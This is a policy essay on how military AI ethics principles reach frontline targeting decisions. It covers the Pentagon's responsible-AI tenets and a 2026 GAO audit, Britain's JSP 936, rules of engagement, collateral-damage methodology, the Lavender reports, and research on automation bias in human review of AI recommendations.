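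Auditors must decide what to measure. Blanchard and colleagues found a preference for numerical measures in defence guidance and warned that using these alone can produce superficial compliance. For example, a team told to reach 95% accuracy might do so by choosing easy test images. Internal auditors know the system better and can see more of it, while external auditors have less reason to be lenient.

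The last area is transparency. A ministry can disclose how the detector works, or how and why people built it. Blanchard and colleagues thought the second kind of disclosure was more important for putting principles into practice, because it shows who decided what. They suggested that where secrecy prevents disclosure, a ministry could at least publish its criteria for withholding information.

They declined to recommend particular settings because they thought each organisation should choose its own with the people concerned. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest work to the ministries that had skipped it. They criticised the Pentagon's guidance more sharply for leaving complex ethical assessments to practitioners "who may lack the necessary expertise". The same problem applies to the officer, who can notice children in the footage but has no test data for deciding what share of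 wrong boxes is tolerable over a city.

### The American pathway and the October 2026 audit

The Pentagon has tried to fill in the missing step. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense sent out a memo that reaffirmed the five principles and set six "foundational tenets" for acting on them. They cover:

- governance, with continuous oversight of AI
- "warfighter trust", meaning that operators know a technology well enough for their confidence in it to be justified
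- care throughout development and purchasing
- requirements validation, a check that a system meets an operational need and that someone has dealt with its risks
- a shared understanding of responsible AI at home and abroad
- a trained workforce

The Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway split the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each with an office in charge and an estimated timetable. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) was to write central guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies, known as components, were to carry out the work and find the staff for it.

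The Pentagon's responsible AI tenets have little legal weight. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review of the programme by Congress's auditor, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the 2021 document is a memo and "not a department instruction". She said people building AI tools understood that the tenets were important, but the tenets weren't rules.

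GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. In February, officials had told the auditors that the department had 378 reported AI use cases, meaning specific jobs for which someone uses AI. They were still collecting information and thought the true total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use case. The cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

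| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in an operational environment | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | Four reported none for their case |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
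| An oversight body set out in guidance | Nine had one or had begun to create one |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

NPR quoted GAO's finding that most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" towards following the tenets, and Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage. A team that has barely built a prototype may not know who will monitor the system in three years. Being at an early stage is a weaker excuse for missing requirements, because a project needs those early.

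Few central staff were available to help. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI division, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three. Officials doubted they would fill the rest while the office was reorganising. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

The council through which components were supposed to share solutions also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news blog's summary of the audit, the Air Force had trouble getting working practices from other components while designing its own oversight, and Joint Staff officials struggled to coordinate work under the 2022 plan. Four components told GAO that they had problems in those months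 that collaboration would have eased. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

Some obstacles lay outside the division. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force complained that it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. A tester can measure such a model's error rate on a set of images, but can't easily predict where else it will fail without knowing what images the supplier trained it on.

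GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both by email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, though only eight days had passed.

### How much ten answers can bear

GAO's ten cases are fewer than 3% of at least 378 projects, and GAO did not claim that they represent the rest. Even if the sample had been random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about one in eight and three in four. GAO therefore did not find that 40% of Pentagon AI projects lack aligned requirements.

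The answers are also self-reports, and they probably make the projects look more careful than they are, because officials were describing their own work to Congress's auditor. Their admissions are therefore stronger evidence than their assurances, so the finding that seven expected continuous monitoring is more doubtful than the finding that four had no aligned requirement. The survey can show that real projects in an armed force that has had AI principles since 2020 sometimes fail to turn those principles into requirements, but not how often.

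The row on risks shows that six offices had found operational risks, as the tenets ask them to do. The other four may have had harmless systems, or may not have looked for risks. A careful auditor would worry more about an office that reports no risks in a battlefield AI system than about one that reports many.

The components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, almost entirely during the months when the council was not meeting. The department's new AI strategy came out in January 2026, so it cannot have caused what they reported. The trouble began earlier. By early 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, had found that the CDAO was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. Without those documents, people elsewhere in the department did not know what the CDAO was responsible for.

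### The British route

Britain has the stronger instrument in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, whose compulsory rules apply at every phase of a system's life. The ministry published its principles in June 2022 but did not issue the directive until November 2024. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), a campaign group's account of papers it had obtained under freedom of information law, described ethical guidance that was still in draft a year after the principles came out. Minutes from the ministry's ethics panel recorded "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction".

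Seventeen organisations within the UK Ministry of Defence, ranging from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters, each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year the officer submits a statement on whether the organisation complies with the ministry's AI policy, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements.

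Officials there said implementation was at "a formative stage". They said the senior officers make sure that processes, training and routes for raising concerns exist, but do not develop, test or certify systems, and are not responsible for assuring a particular system or for its "direct operational deployment". If the truck detector draws bad boxes over a city, the senior officer is responsible for whether the organisation had a way of testing for that, while someone else is responsible for the test itself.

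Large organisations ordinarily divide work this way, but the published material makes it hard to find out who else is involved. Local staff manage most risks at "the lowest appropriate level", while novel, risky or contentious uses may go as high as ministers. Outside experts seem to have noticed the difficulty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members discussing a refresh of the policy in December suggested case studies to explain who makes decisions "beyond Responsible AI Senior Officers". They also asked to meet more often, having last met in February, a gap about as long as the American council's.

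In their statements, the senior officers agreed that the main obstacle was a shortage of suitably qualified people. More than half of the organisations had introduced ethics guidance and training, and some had begun to appoint working-level officers below the senior ones. Nearly a year after the directive, the ministry wrote that turning policy into usable guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task", so the step that Blanchard and colleagues thought missing in 2024 was still incomplete.

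The British document is in one respect weaker evidence than the American audit, because it summarises statements by the ministry's own officials and gives no counts of systems tested, refused or withdrawn. The ministry concluded that its level of governance "matches the level of AI activity", as one would expect of an organisation assessing itself, and outsiders cannot check this without the underlying statements. Its admissions, like those of the American components, are more credible. Both countries report too few qualified people and a lack of guidance for particular uses, although their policy instruments are very different. This suggests that making the rules compulsory is not enough.

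### Obstacles that reinforce one another

*Seven Barriers to The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Toffert, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of more than 1,000 publications. Its seven barriers fall into four groups, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI ethics in defence faces a paradox* (2026) lists as governance and structure, conceptual ambiguity, strategic constraints, and shortages of skills and dedicated funding. The institute, where the research group is based, attributed the failure to how the barriers interact, with the pressure shifting to the next barrier when one is fixed.

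The problems in the British report form a loop of this kind. Organisations lack qualified people, so some cannot act as "intelligent customers" who know what to ask of a supplier. Contract terms then differ between organisations, and several teams may do the same assurance work separately, which takes up more of the qualified people's time. Hiring a few specialists would help only until the next set of mismatched contracts. In the United States, a short-staffed office let the council lapse while it finished a toolkit, and components that might have agreed on the meaning of a vague tenet each interpreted it alone. A charter would oblige people to meet, but the Marines would still lack the tools on classified systems.

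The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of AI in Defence*, which describes a project for the British defence laboratory, identifies pressures from outside the ministries: rivalry between states, fragmented international regulation and public narratives that put military superiority ahead of ethics. A ministry can write better requirements on its own but cannot end rivalry between states.

Toffert and colleagues proposed more coherent governance across organisations, investment in skilled staff, and ethical oversight throughout a system's life instead of a compliance check at the end. The advice is sound but rather general. A review of publications is good at showing which obstacles people write about, and governance scholars tend to find governance problems. Such a review can't easily show which barrier to tackle first, which an official with three staff for ten posts would want to know.

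If the barriers do reinforce one another, the seven-step calculation from the study of Oakland needs correcting. It treated each step as independent, but a shortage of testers could cause failures at several steps in the same programme. A well-staffed programme might then preserve the "reliable" principle through every step to the operator, while an understaffed one would lose it at almost every step, and an average across the department would describe neither. GAO's ten cases are too few to test whether failures cluster in this way, but an auditor with access to all 378 could check.

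### Instructions to go faster

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, whose emphasis GAO's auditors described as a "wartime footing", calls for an "AI-first" force. It set new timelines for developing AI and told the department to measure how new capabilities affect the mission. It also changed what officials must mean by "Responsible AI". Under the 2021 tenets, a programme manager demonstrating Responsible AI would have looked for test results, trained operators and a monitoring plan. The strategy instead asks for models without supplier restrictions, which a manager could secure with a contract clause, and makes "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying them.

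Hegseth gave the department's reasons in a speech at SpaceX that month. He complained that staffing and committee cycles take months or years, predicted a race in military AI for the foreseeable future, and argued that the dangers of going too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument is serious because if an opponent fields a better detector first, soldiers may die while a committee discusses false alarms, and the delay will not appear in an audit of AI risks. Members of the British ethics panel similarly asked the ministry to consider the ethical risks of not using AI.

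Before 2026 the Pentagon argued that responsibility and speed went together. The 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy, since troops adopt equipment they trust. GAO still reasons this way, as do the British officials who see the directive as giving project teams confidence to proceed. Both sides want faster adoption but disagree about whether testing slows it down or speeds it up. The answer probably depends on the system. Users of faulty software for ordering uniforms soon notice the problem and somebody fixes it, but a faulty truck detector can go on making high-confidence errors for months because few of the people it misidentifies can report them.

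The strategy doesn't formally contradict "reliable", since a model with no usage restrictions can still be tested on 7,200 images. But the two compete for officials' time and attention. The strategy has deadlines and a measure of success, while the tenets have a memo and three staff. Officials who answer for both will usually attend first to the one whose results are measured. Lipsky described the same mechanism in welfare offices. Its presence at headquarters supports the view that the principle is often set aside well above the officer's level.

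Organisational changes have had a similar effect. Until August 2025 the head of the CDAO reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main business is new technology. It must also align existing guidance with the strategy, so the few people who know the old tenets best may spend their time revising them.

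### Suppliers' terms

The strategy's objection to usage policies suggests another way a principle might reach the front line. Companies that sell access to large AI models set terms for what customers may do with them. Unlike a memo, these terms are part of a contract, and the company can withdraw the service or train its model to refuse some requests. A supplier's licence could in theory bind a ministry's staff to a principle that the ministry has failed to write into its own orders.

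The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested this in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to lift its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. One of its reasons for the weapons limit was that current models were not reliable enough. The supplier was therefore applying the first test of the department's own principle to a use the department wanted to keep open. The department insisted on access for any lawful purpose, then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for products that an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic went to court, and on 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny.

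The department's case is stronger than the label it chose. Elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they use force, whereas a company answers to its owners, can change its terms at any time, and may know nothing of the operation in question. The law already restricts surveillance, and the department's Directive 3000.09 sets conditions on autonomy in weapons. A commander would reasonably object to losing a tool mid-campaign because a company in San Francisco had changed its published terms. The counterargument is that a supplier may know better than any buyer where its model fails, and that warning of those limits does not usurp the government's authority.

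Whoever wins, such terms would do little for the officer with the yellow boxes. Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that attack without a human decision, and here the officer decides. A licence that rules out full autonomy sets no standard for the share of wrong boxes, the age of the image or the seconds available to look at it. Usage terms work best when they permit or ban whole categories of use, but most of what "reliable" requires concerns uses that are already permitted. The terms also bind only the customers of the company that writes them, so a buyer who dislikes them can look for a supplier without any.

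Ministries can also use contracts to hold suppliers to their principles, and this looks more promising. A buyer can insist on error rates for named conditions, access to information about training data, and a right to audit. The Defense Innovation Unit's guidance treats a supplier's refusal of outside audits, without a very good reason, as "a red flag". Blanchard and colleagues wanted to treat refusal of ethics audits the same way. The Air Force's complaint about opaque models suggests that some buyers had not secured such terms, or had no power to. British organisations reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and the ministry has encouraged the senior officers to work on them with its commercial teams.

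The Pentagon could learn from its own purchases which clauses work. But in a separate review of AI buying, GAO found that the Pentagon, the Department of Veterans Affairs and two other civil agencies had no policies requiring staff to collect such lessons. A programme office that negotiates a good testing clause for its truck detector may therefore be the only office to use it.

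## Rules of engagement and target approval

An AI principle could reach the officer without going through a programme office if someone wrote it into the orders. For a strike, the most important orders are the rules of engagement (ROE).

### Who writes the orders

Military legal advisers usually write and manage rules of engagement (ROE), but governments and senior commanders decide much of their content. The San Remo Handbook, a standard guide to drafting ROE, describes them as "a mix of military and political policy requirements" within legal limits, as quoted in Tobias Vestner's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024).

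Suppose a force wants to stop an enemy moving supplies along a road near a border. The law of war allows attacks on military trucks unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The government wants good relations with the neighbouring country, so it forbids strikes within ten kilometres of the border unless headquarters approves. The commander needs a bridge on the road for a later advance and forbids anything that could damage it. An officer receives all of this as one set of orders. Policy and the mission can narrow what the law allows but cannot widen it. A strike on a truck crossing the bridge could therefore be lawful and still break the rules.

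ROE work alongside other directives. A targeting directive may restrict what forces can attack and set limits on collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. A tactical directive may restrict one type of weapon or mission. ROE also usually specify who at each level of command may change a given limit, so a limit can change during an operation without any new law or published policy.

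Most soldiers never see the full rules. Many carry a card with a simplified version, which on this road might have three lines: make sure the vehicle is military, stay clear of the bridge, ask if unsure. The card would probably leave out the ten-kilometre rule, because only people who can order air strikes need it.

Vestner proposed using rules of engagement (ROE) to regulate military AI. They could limit a system to a geographical area or a list of tasks, set time checks, specify how closely a person must supervise it, and require an operator to call a superior when something unexpected happens. Such rules would supply much of what the one-word principles leave out, but Vestner did not cite a force that had adopted the proposal. Governments seldom publish the ROE they are using, so outsiders cannot easily check whether any now cover AI. Academics have at least begun work on such rules, since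 the Asser Institute's *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* announced an expert workshop to draft some.

### Six steps to an approved strike

The latest publicly available edition of American targeting doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Doctrine is less binding than an order, since commanders may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it. *Joint Publication 3-60* separates deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations. An enemy truck repair workshop would normally go through the deliberate process, while a truck that a drone spots on the road would go through the dynamic one, which applies the same legal tests but often with less information on file.

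The process starts when someone in the air, land or sea force, or in an intelligence agency, nominates the workshop as a target and opens an electronic folder for the imagery, intelligence and legal information. Analysts add to the folder until the workshop qualifies for a list of candidate targets.

Staff then have to identify the building as a military workshop and not an ordinary garage. Vetting, in which intelligence agencies check a target's function, is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of error, because vetting every target would overload the analysts. The agencies' answers don't bind the commander. A board then validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the ROE. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported that a separate manual on target development warns in bold type that failures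 of "due diligence" can have strategic consequences.

Staff also check the no-strike list, a database of places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies that international law or the ROE protect. Regional commands maintain the list, and it protects only places entered correctly, which is one reason the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has drawn so much attention. A separate list covers restricted targets, which forces may attack only under stated conditions.

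Estimating collateral damage is the most technical step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a newer edition has replaced, divides the work into five levels. At each level the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, whose size depends on the weapon and on how much risk the method accepts. If no protected building or other civilian object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where the area shrinks because the weapon is more restricted, for example by having to explode underground. In a diagram by Van Hoofstat (2017), the hazard distance falls from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4. At level 5 the analyst estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure.

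Someone had to choose the accepted risk at every level. For the first three, it is a less than 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. The method leaves out people who walk or drive past, and explosions that the strike sets off in stored weapons or fuel. In Mosul in March 2017, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike did not know civilians were there.

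A legal adviser then tells the commander whether the strike would comply with the law and the ROE. British practice adds a policy adviser. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes the lawyer's question as "could we" and the policy adviser's as "should we". A lawful strike might still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence.

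Finally, a commander with the required authority approves the strike. The Joint Chiefs specify that the decision must not rest on a casualty estimate alone. When the expected harm exceeds the criteria set for the region, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president.

### Choices the software makes first

Maven's detections can feed target nomination, its rankings can feed prioritisation, and its weapon comparisons belong to the stage at which staff estimate effects. Doctrine gives these jobs to different people, but Maven brings them together on one screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had needed 2,000 in 2003. Some of the other 1,980 presumably moved information between offices, but others may have been in a position to notice that something was wrong.

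An unnamed official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* described staff giving a generative AI system a list of possible targets and asking it to rank them based on factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the recommendations. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool that would speed up this process further.

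By the time the officer sees a recommendation, other people have already made several choices, often without issuing an order. Developers chose which kinds of object the detector looks for. Someone pointed it at one district and not another, and someone set the confidence score above which it draws a box. That setting affects the officer's workload as well as the accuracy of the boxes. The truck detector described earlier drew about 119 boxes in a city with 20 military trucks, and 19 of the boxes were right. If an administrator lowers the cut-off so that the detector finds all 20 trucks but also draws 300 false boxes, the officer has 320 boxes to review, only one in sixteen of them right, and almost two-thirds less time for each.

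The order of the list matters for the same reason. If the software puts the quickest strikes at the top, the officer will look most carefully at the targets closest to an aircraft. The analyst Peter Layton has argued that AI favours easier targets over harder ones, according to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

The table shows where an AI principle could enter the process. The software choices are possibilities, and the orders in the last column are invented.

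| Step | What staff check | What software may have settled already | An order that would apply a principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The target serves the commander's objectives | Which objects get a box | Use the detector only on terrain where it has passed a test ("Reliable") |
| Identification | The target is what the folder describes, and the law and ROE allow an attack | Which reports and images the folder contains | Confirm with a source the software did not use ("Traceable") |
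| No-strike list | The place is not on the list | Whether two records refer to the same building | Check the date of the record and the newest image ("Traceable") |
| Collateral damage | Expected harm is within the limit | The hazard area and the number of people in it | Compare past estimates with actual deaths ("Reliable") |
| Legal advice | The strike complies with the law and ROE | The summary the lawyer reads | Tell the lawyer which facts came from software ("Traceable") |
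| Approval | The military gain justifies the expected harm | The order of the list and the suggested weapon | Refer upwards any target that only software has identified ("Responsible") |

The published doctrine contains no such orders. It could not have referred to the Defense Department's principles because it came out two years before the department adopted them. The department approved a new edition in April 2026 but has not released it, so the public cannot tell whether "Responsible" or "Traceable" appears anywhere in it. Amoussou (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, wrote that a person starts every action under the existing rules, while the new text envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the new wording as "systems where AI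 initiates actions with human monitoring". An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

Other documents have the same gap. A Modern War Institute article called AI "underdeveloped" in the doctrine for the Army's targeting method. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House draft of the defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports target development or recommends strikes. Meanwhile, Maven has spread to every regional command, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported a plan to give it permanent funding.

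### Six minutes per target

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets during a ten-hour shift and the orders require a decision on all of them. That leaves six minutes per target. The table gives invented but fairly modest times for the required checks.

| Check | Minutes per target | Staff hours for 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Read the folder and look at the newest imagery | 4 | 6.7 |
| Confirm the identification with a second source | 6 | 10.0 |
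| Check the no-strike list | 1 | 1.7 |
| Estimate collateral damage | 5 | 8.3 |
| Get legal advice | 3 | 5.0 |
| Make the decision | 1 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 33.3 |

One person doing all the work could finish 30 targets. Four people working in parallel could finish all 100, with about seven hours to spare between them. If one target in ten also needed a full casualty estimate, which takes an extra 20 minutes, those estimates would use about half of the spare time. Six minutes per target is therefore plenty for a commander who decides on cases that other people have prepared, but far too little for an officer who also has to prepare them. An order requiring "a human decision on every target" would allow either arrangement.

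The officer working alone has to skip something, most likely the second source, because checking it takes longest and skipping it makes no visible difference on most days. A commander could also make the omission official. One line in the orders allowing the software's match to count as confirmation would save ten staff hours per shift. The published principles would not change and a person would still approve each strike, but there would no longer be an independent check.

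Preparing targets in advance can ease the time pressure on approval. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that the US struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran within a week of starting its campaign, and Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reported that the eventual total passed 13,000. Many of the early targets must have been in folders staff had prepared long before the war, so dividing the hours by the number of strikes understates the care they received. But the information in a folder can go out of date, so someone still needs time to check that it is accurate.

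The Cove's article imagines a harder case, in which an Australian commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but has not been told. At that speed, one person could decide on 400 targets in a ten-hour shift.

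### The Lavender reports

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Israeli targeting in Gaza in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that scored people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Although the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong, officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

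Two of the officers also said that in the early weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that could kill 15 or 20 civilians. They said it had previously accepted no civilian deaths for targets of that rank, and that it approved more than 100 for some senior commanders. One officer said the number of people on the list depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative at the time.

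In statements quoted by The Cove, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledged that Lavender existed but rejected the account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the figures "baseless in fact".

In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, and maintained that its forces had followed the law. The change in the rules is therefore much better established than the 20 seconds. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) also cites a 2025 *Guardian* investigation that found a civilian death rate of 83% in the Israeli military's own data. That figure covers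 the whole war, so it cannot be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the limits on civilian deaths, the weapons or the crowded city.

Any army that uses AI recommendations on this scale needs a written procedure for human review. The Cove's article argues that the exact figures therefore hardly matter, but they matter a good deal because they affect how closely officers can check each name. At 20 seconds each, five officers could review 37,000 names in about 41 hours. At 200 seconds each, they would need ten 41-hour weeks, but they could read at least a summary of the evidence for each name. If the 10% error rate was right, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and finding them would depend on officers reading that evidence.

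### A number in the orders

If the officers' accounts are accurate, the army changed how much control people had over strikes by changing the permitted toll, the definition of a target and the amount of checking expected. A sample target sheet in Van Hoofstat's slides illustrates the effect of the permitted toll. The target is a headquarters, and the estimate for an attack with one type of bomb is 250 casualties by day and 12 by night. The sheet carries the instruction "Night time attack only". With the same estimate, evidence and training, an officer would have to refer even the night attack to someone senior under a limit of 10, could approve it only at night under a limit of 30, and could approve it at any hour under a limit of 300.

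For years the US set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" for strikes, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer had to ask a higher authority for approval. According to Defense Daily, the limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until commanders relaxed it at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had not found the number effective or useful. The basic legal rule, that civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, stayed the same throughout.

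The limit's effect in practice is less clear. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who was a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State, recalled phoning General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin left it to his judgment "100 times out of 100". So the limit did not stop those strikes, but a second person had to hear about each one. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, saw strong evidence that civilians fare better under lower limits. Others doubted that the casualty estimates were reliable. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, said his team had used old census figures and that the Pentagon did not check its predictions against actual deaths.

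Dropping the numerical limit arguably gave commanders more room to exercise the "appropriate levels of judgment and care" that a later principle required. Critics thought it also removed the point at which someone had to discuss the civilians at risk. The principle is so general that it is compatible with a limit of zero, a limit of 30 or no limit. An outsider would learn more about how much control people had over a strike from the current limit, and from who could waive it, than from the principle.

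The US moved its limits for political and military reasons, mostly before Maven existed, and Israel changed its rules in response to an attack, so this does not show that AI caused any of the changes. But a loose limit matters more when software nominates targets quickly. An officer who receives ten nominations a day can still hesitate over each one, whatever the order permits, but one who receives several hundred will decide most of them by whether they fall within the limit.

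### If the orders already carry the law

The history of the casualty limits supports the view that separate AI principles add little, because the decisive rules were all in the orders. The law of war already requires commanders to limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and military lawyers advise them on it, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. On this view, an officer who orders a strike based on a yellow box over a city, knowing that five out of six such boxes are wrong, has already failed to take feasible precautions, and no principle called "Reliable" is needed to show that. A defence ministry that wants more care can lower a casualty limit or require a second source, and soldiers will have to obey.

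Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes the Pentagon's demand that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. That demand nearly makes this view official policy.

The argument is largely right about the moment of decision, since military discipline enforces orders, not principles. But the officer in the example has to know that five out of six of the detector's boxes are wrong. The officer can know this only if someone tested the detector over a city and passed on the result, and ROE written for an operation cannot make up for a test that nobody ran two years earlier. "Reliable" and "Traceable" mostly cover that earlier work, so they could help even if no officer ever read them.

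The relevant law is not fully settled. States wrote guiding principles for AI partly because of doubt about how to interpret existing law, according to HCSS's *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025). Close allies also disagree about the wording of older rules. When NATO (2016) published its targeting doctrine, the United States declined to endorse a passage requiring "all feasible precautions" to limit civilian harm because it thought the passage based the duty on the wrong legal principle.

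The law also doesn't give a number for how sure an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observed that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold, "certain enough". Detection software needs a numerical threshold, so somebody picks one, and a score of 0.94 can then look like an answer to the legal question. The score measures how well an image matches the software's training, which is different from the probability that the target is lawful.

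Orders can deal with this confusion without mentioning a principle. The Cove's article includes a draft script of five questions for a legal officer to ask before a strike that AI has recommended. The first is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds, "independent of the AI". Another is where the data behind the recommendation came from, and the last is what the legal officer would want to know with ten more seconds. Australia published its military AI policy in March 2026, but its published targeting doctrine still has no standard for these cases, so the article suggests that units write their own procedures and try them on exercises.

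## How operators follow, adapt or overrule AI recommendations

A legal officer's list of questions helps only if the person asking them is prepared to disagree with the software. The published principles of "judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" also depend on someone being willing to catch its mistakes. Psychologists have been testing whether people do this since at least the 1990s, when they studied pilots in automated cockpits.

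### Three ways to treat a yellow box

The officer can defer to the software, ignore it, or combine its advice with other evidence. Psychologists call excessive deference automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a farm vehicle because the software marked it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a rocket launcher because the software didn't mark it. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable.

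A single decision rarely shows which of these an officer is doing. An officer who approves a correct detection may have checked it carefully or barely looked. The difference appears only when the advice is wrong, so the most useful studies either give people wrong advice on purpose or use a fault in a real system.

Practitioners' own accounts give a fairly encouraging picture. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in British and American children's services about three tools that flag or score children at risk. Nine combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with two people counted in two groups. One of the nine said, "I'm not going to take what the tool says as gospel".

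Interviews are weak evidence here, since few professionals would say they defer to a tool without question. The one person who deferred had said early in the interview that the tool's flags would not guide her decision. Snow then asked her to imagine a child with five flags whom she knew personally and had no concerns about, and she said she would investigate at once. Snow thought this might be caution about risk and not automation bias. Two of the four sites were also not yet using their tools, so their staff were predicting their own behaviour.

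Combining did not guarantee good judgment either. Seven of the nine also showed some bias when Snow gave them invented cases. In one, the tool rated a boy as low risk, but the workers heard that an almost identical child the week before had turned out to be a victim of abuse. Several said this would make them more cautious, which Snow classed as letting a vivid memory distort judgment. That seems a little harsh, since one missed case is still some evidence against a tool, though weak.

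Snow found that people who combined the tool's recommendations with their own judgment tended to understand the tool, accept that human judgment has limits, see a use for the tool and have some way to get it changed. They also tended to find that its recommendations matched their own views, which is a weaker reason to trust it. One worker went to a school to discuss a child flagged as high-risk and learned that the child had died. Her complaints about old data changed nothing, and she stopped using the tool. A colleague working with the same tool and data joined a pilot to improve the data and kept using the tool.

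Neither training nor years of experience explained the differences. Some people had received the same training on the same tool and understood it very differently. If principles fail at the frontline, we would expect this kind of variation among people who work under the same conditions, so the finding is a small piece of evidence for that view, though it comes from only 13 people.

### What pushes people each way

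*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research showing that people tend to defer more to algorithms when tasks are difficult or time is short. A heavy workload would have the same effect on the officer with six minutes per target, because accepting a recommendation is faster than checking it. People rely less on an algorithm after they see it repeat a mistake, but they tolerate its mistakes better if they have some control over its output.

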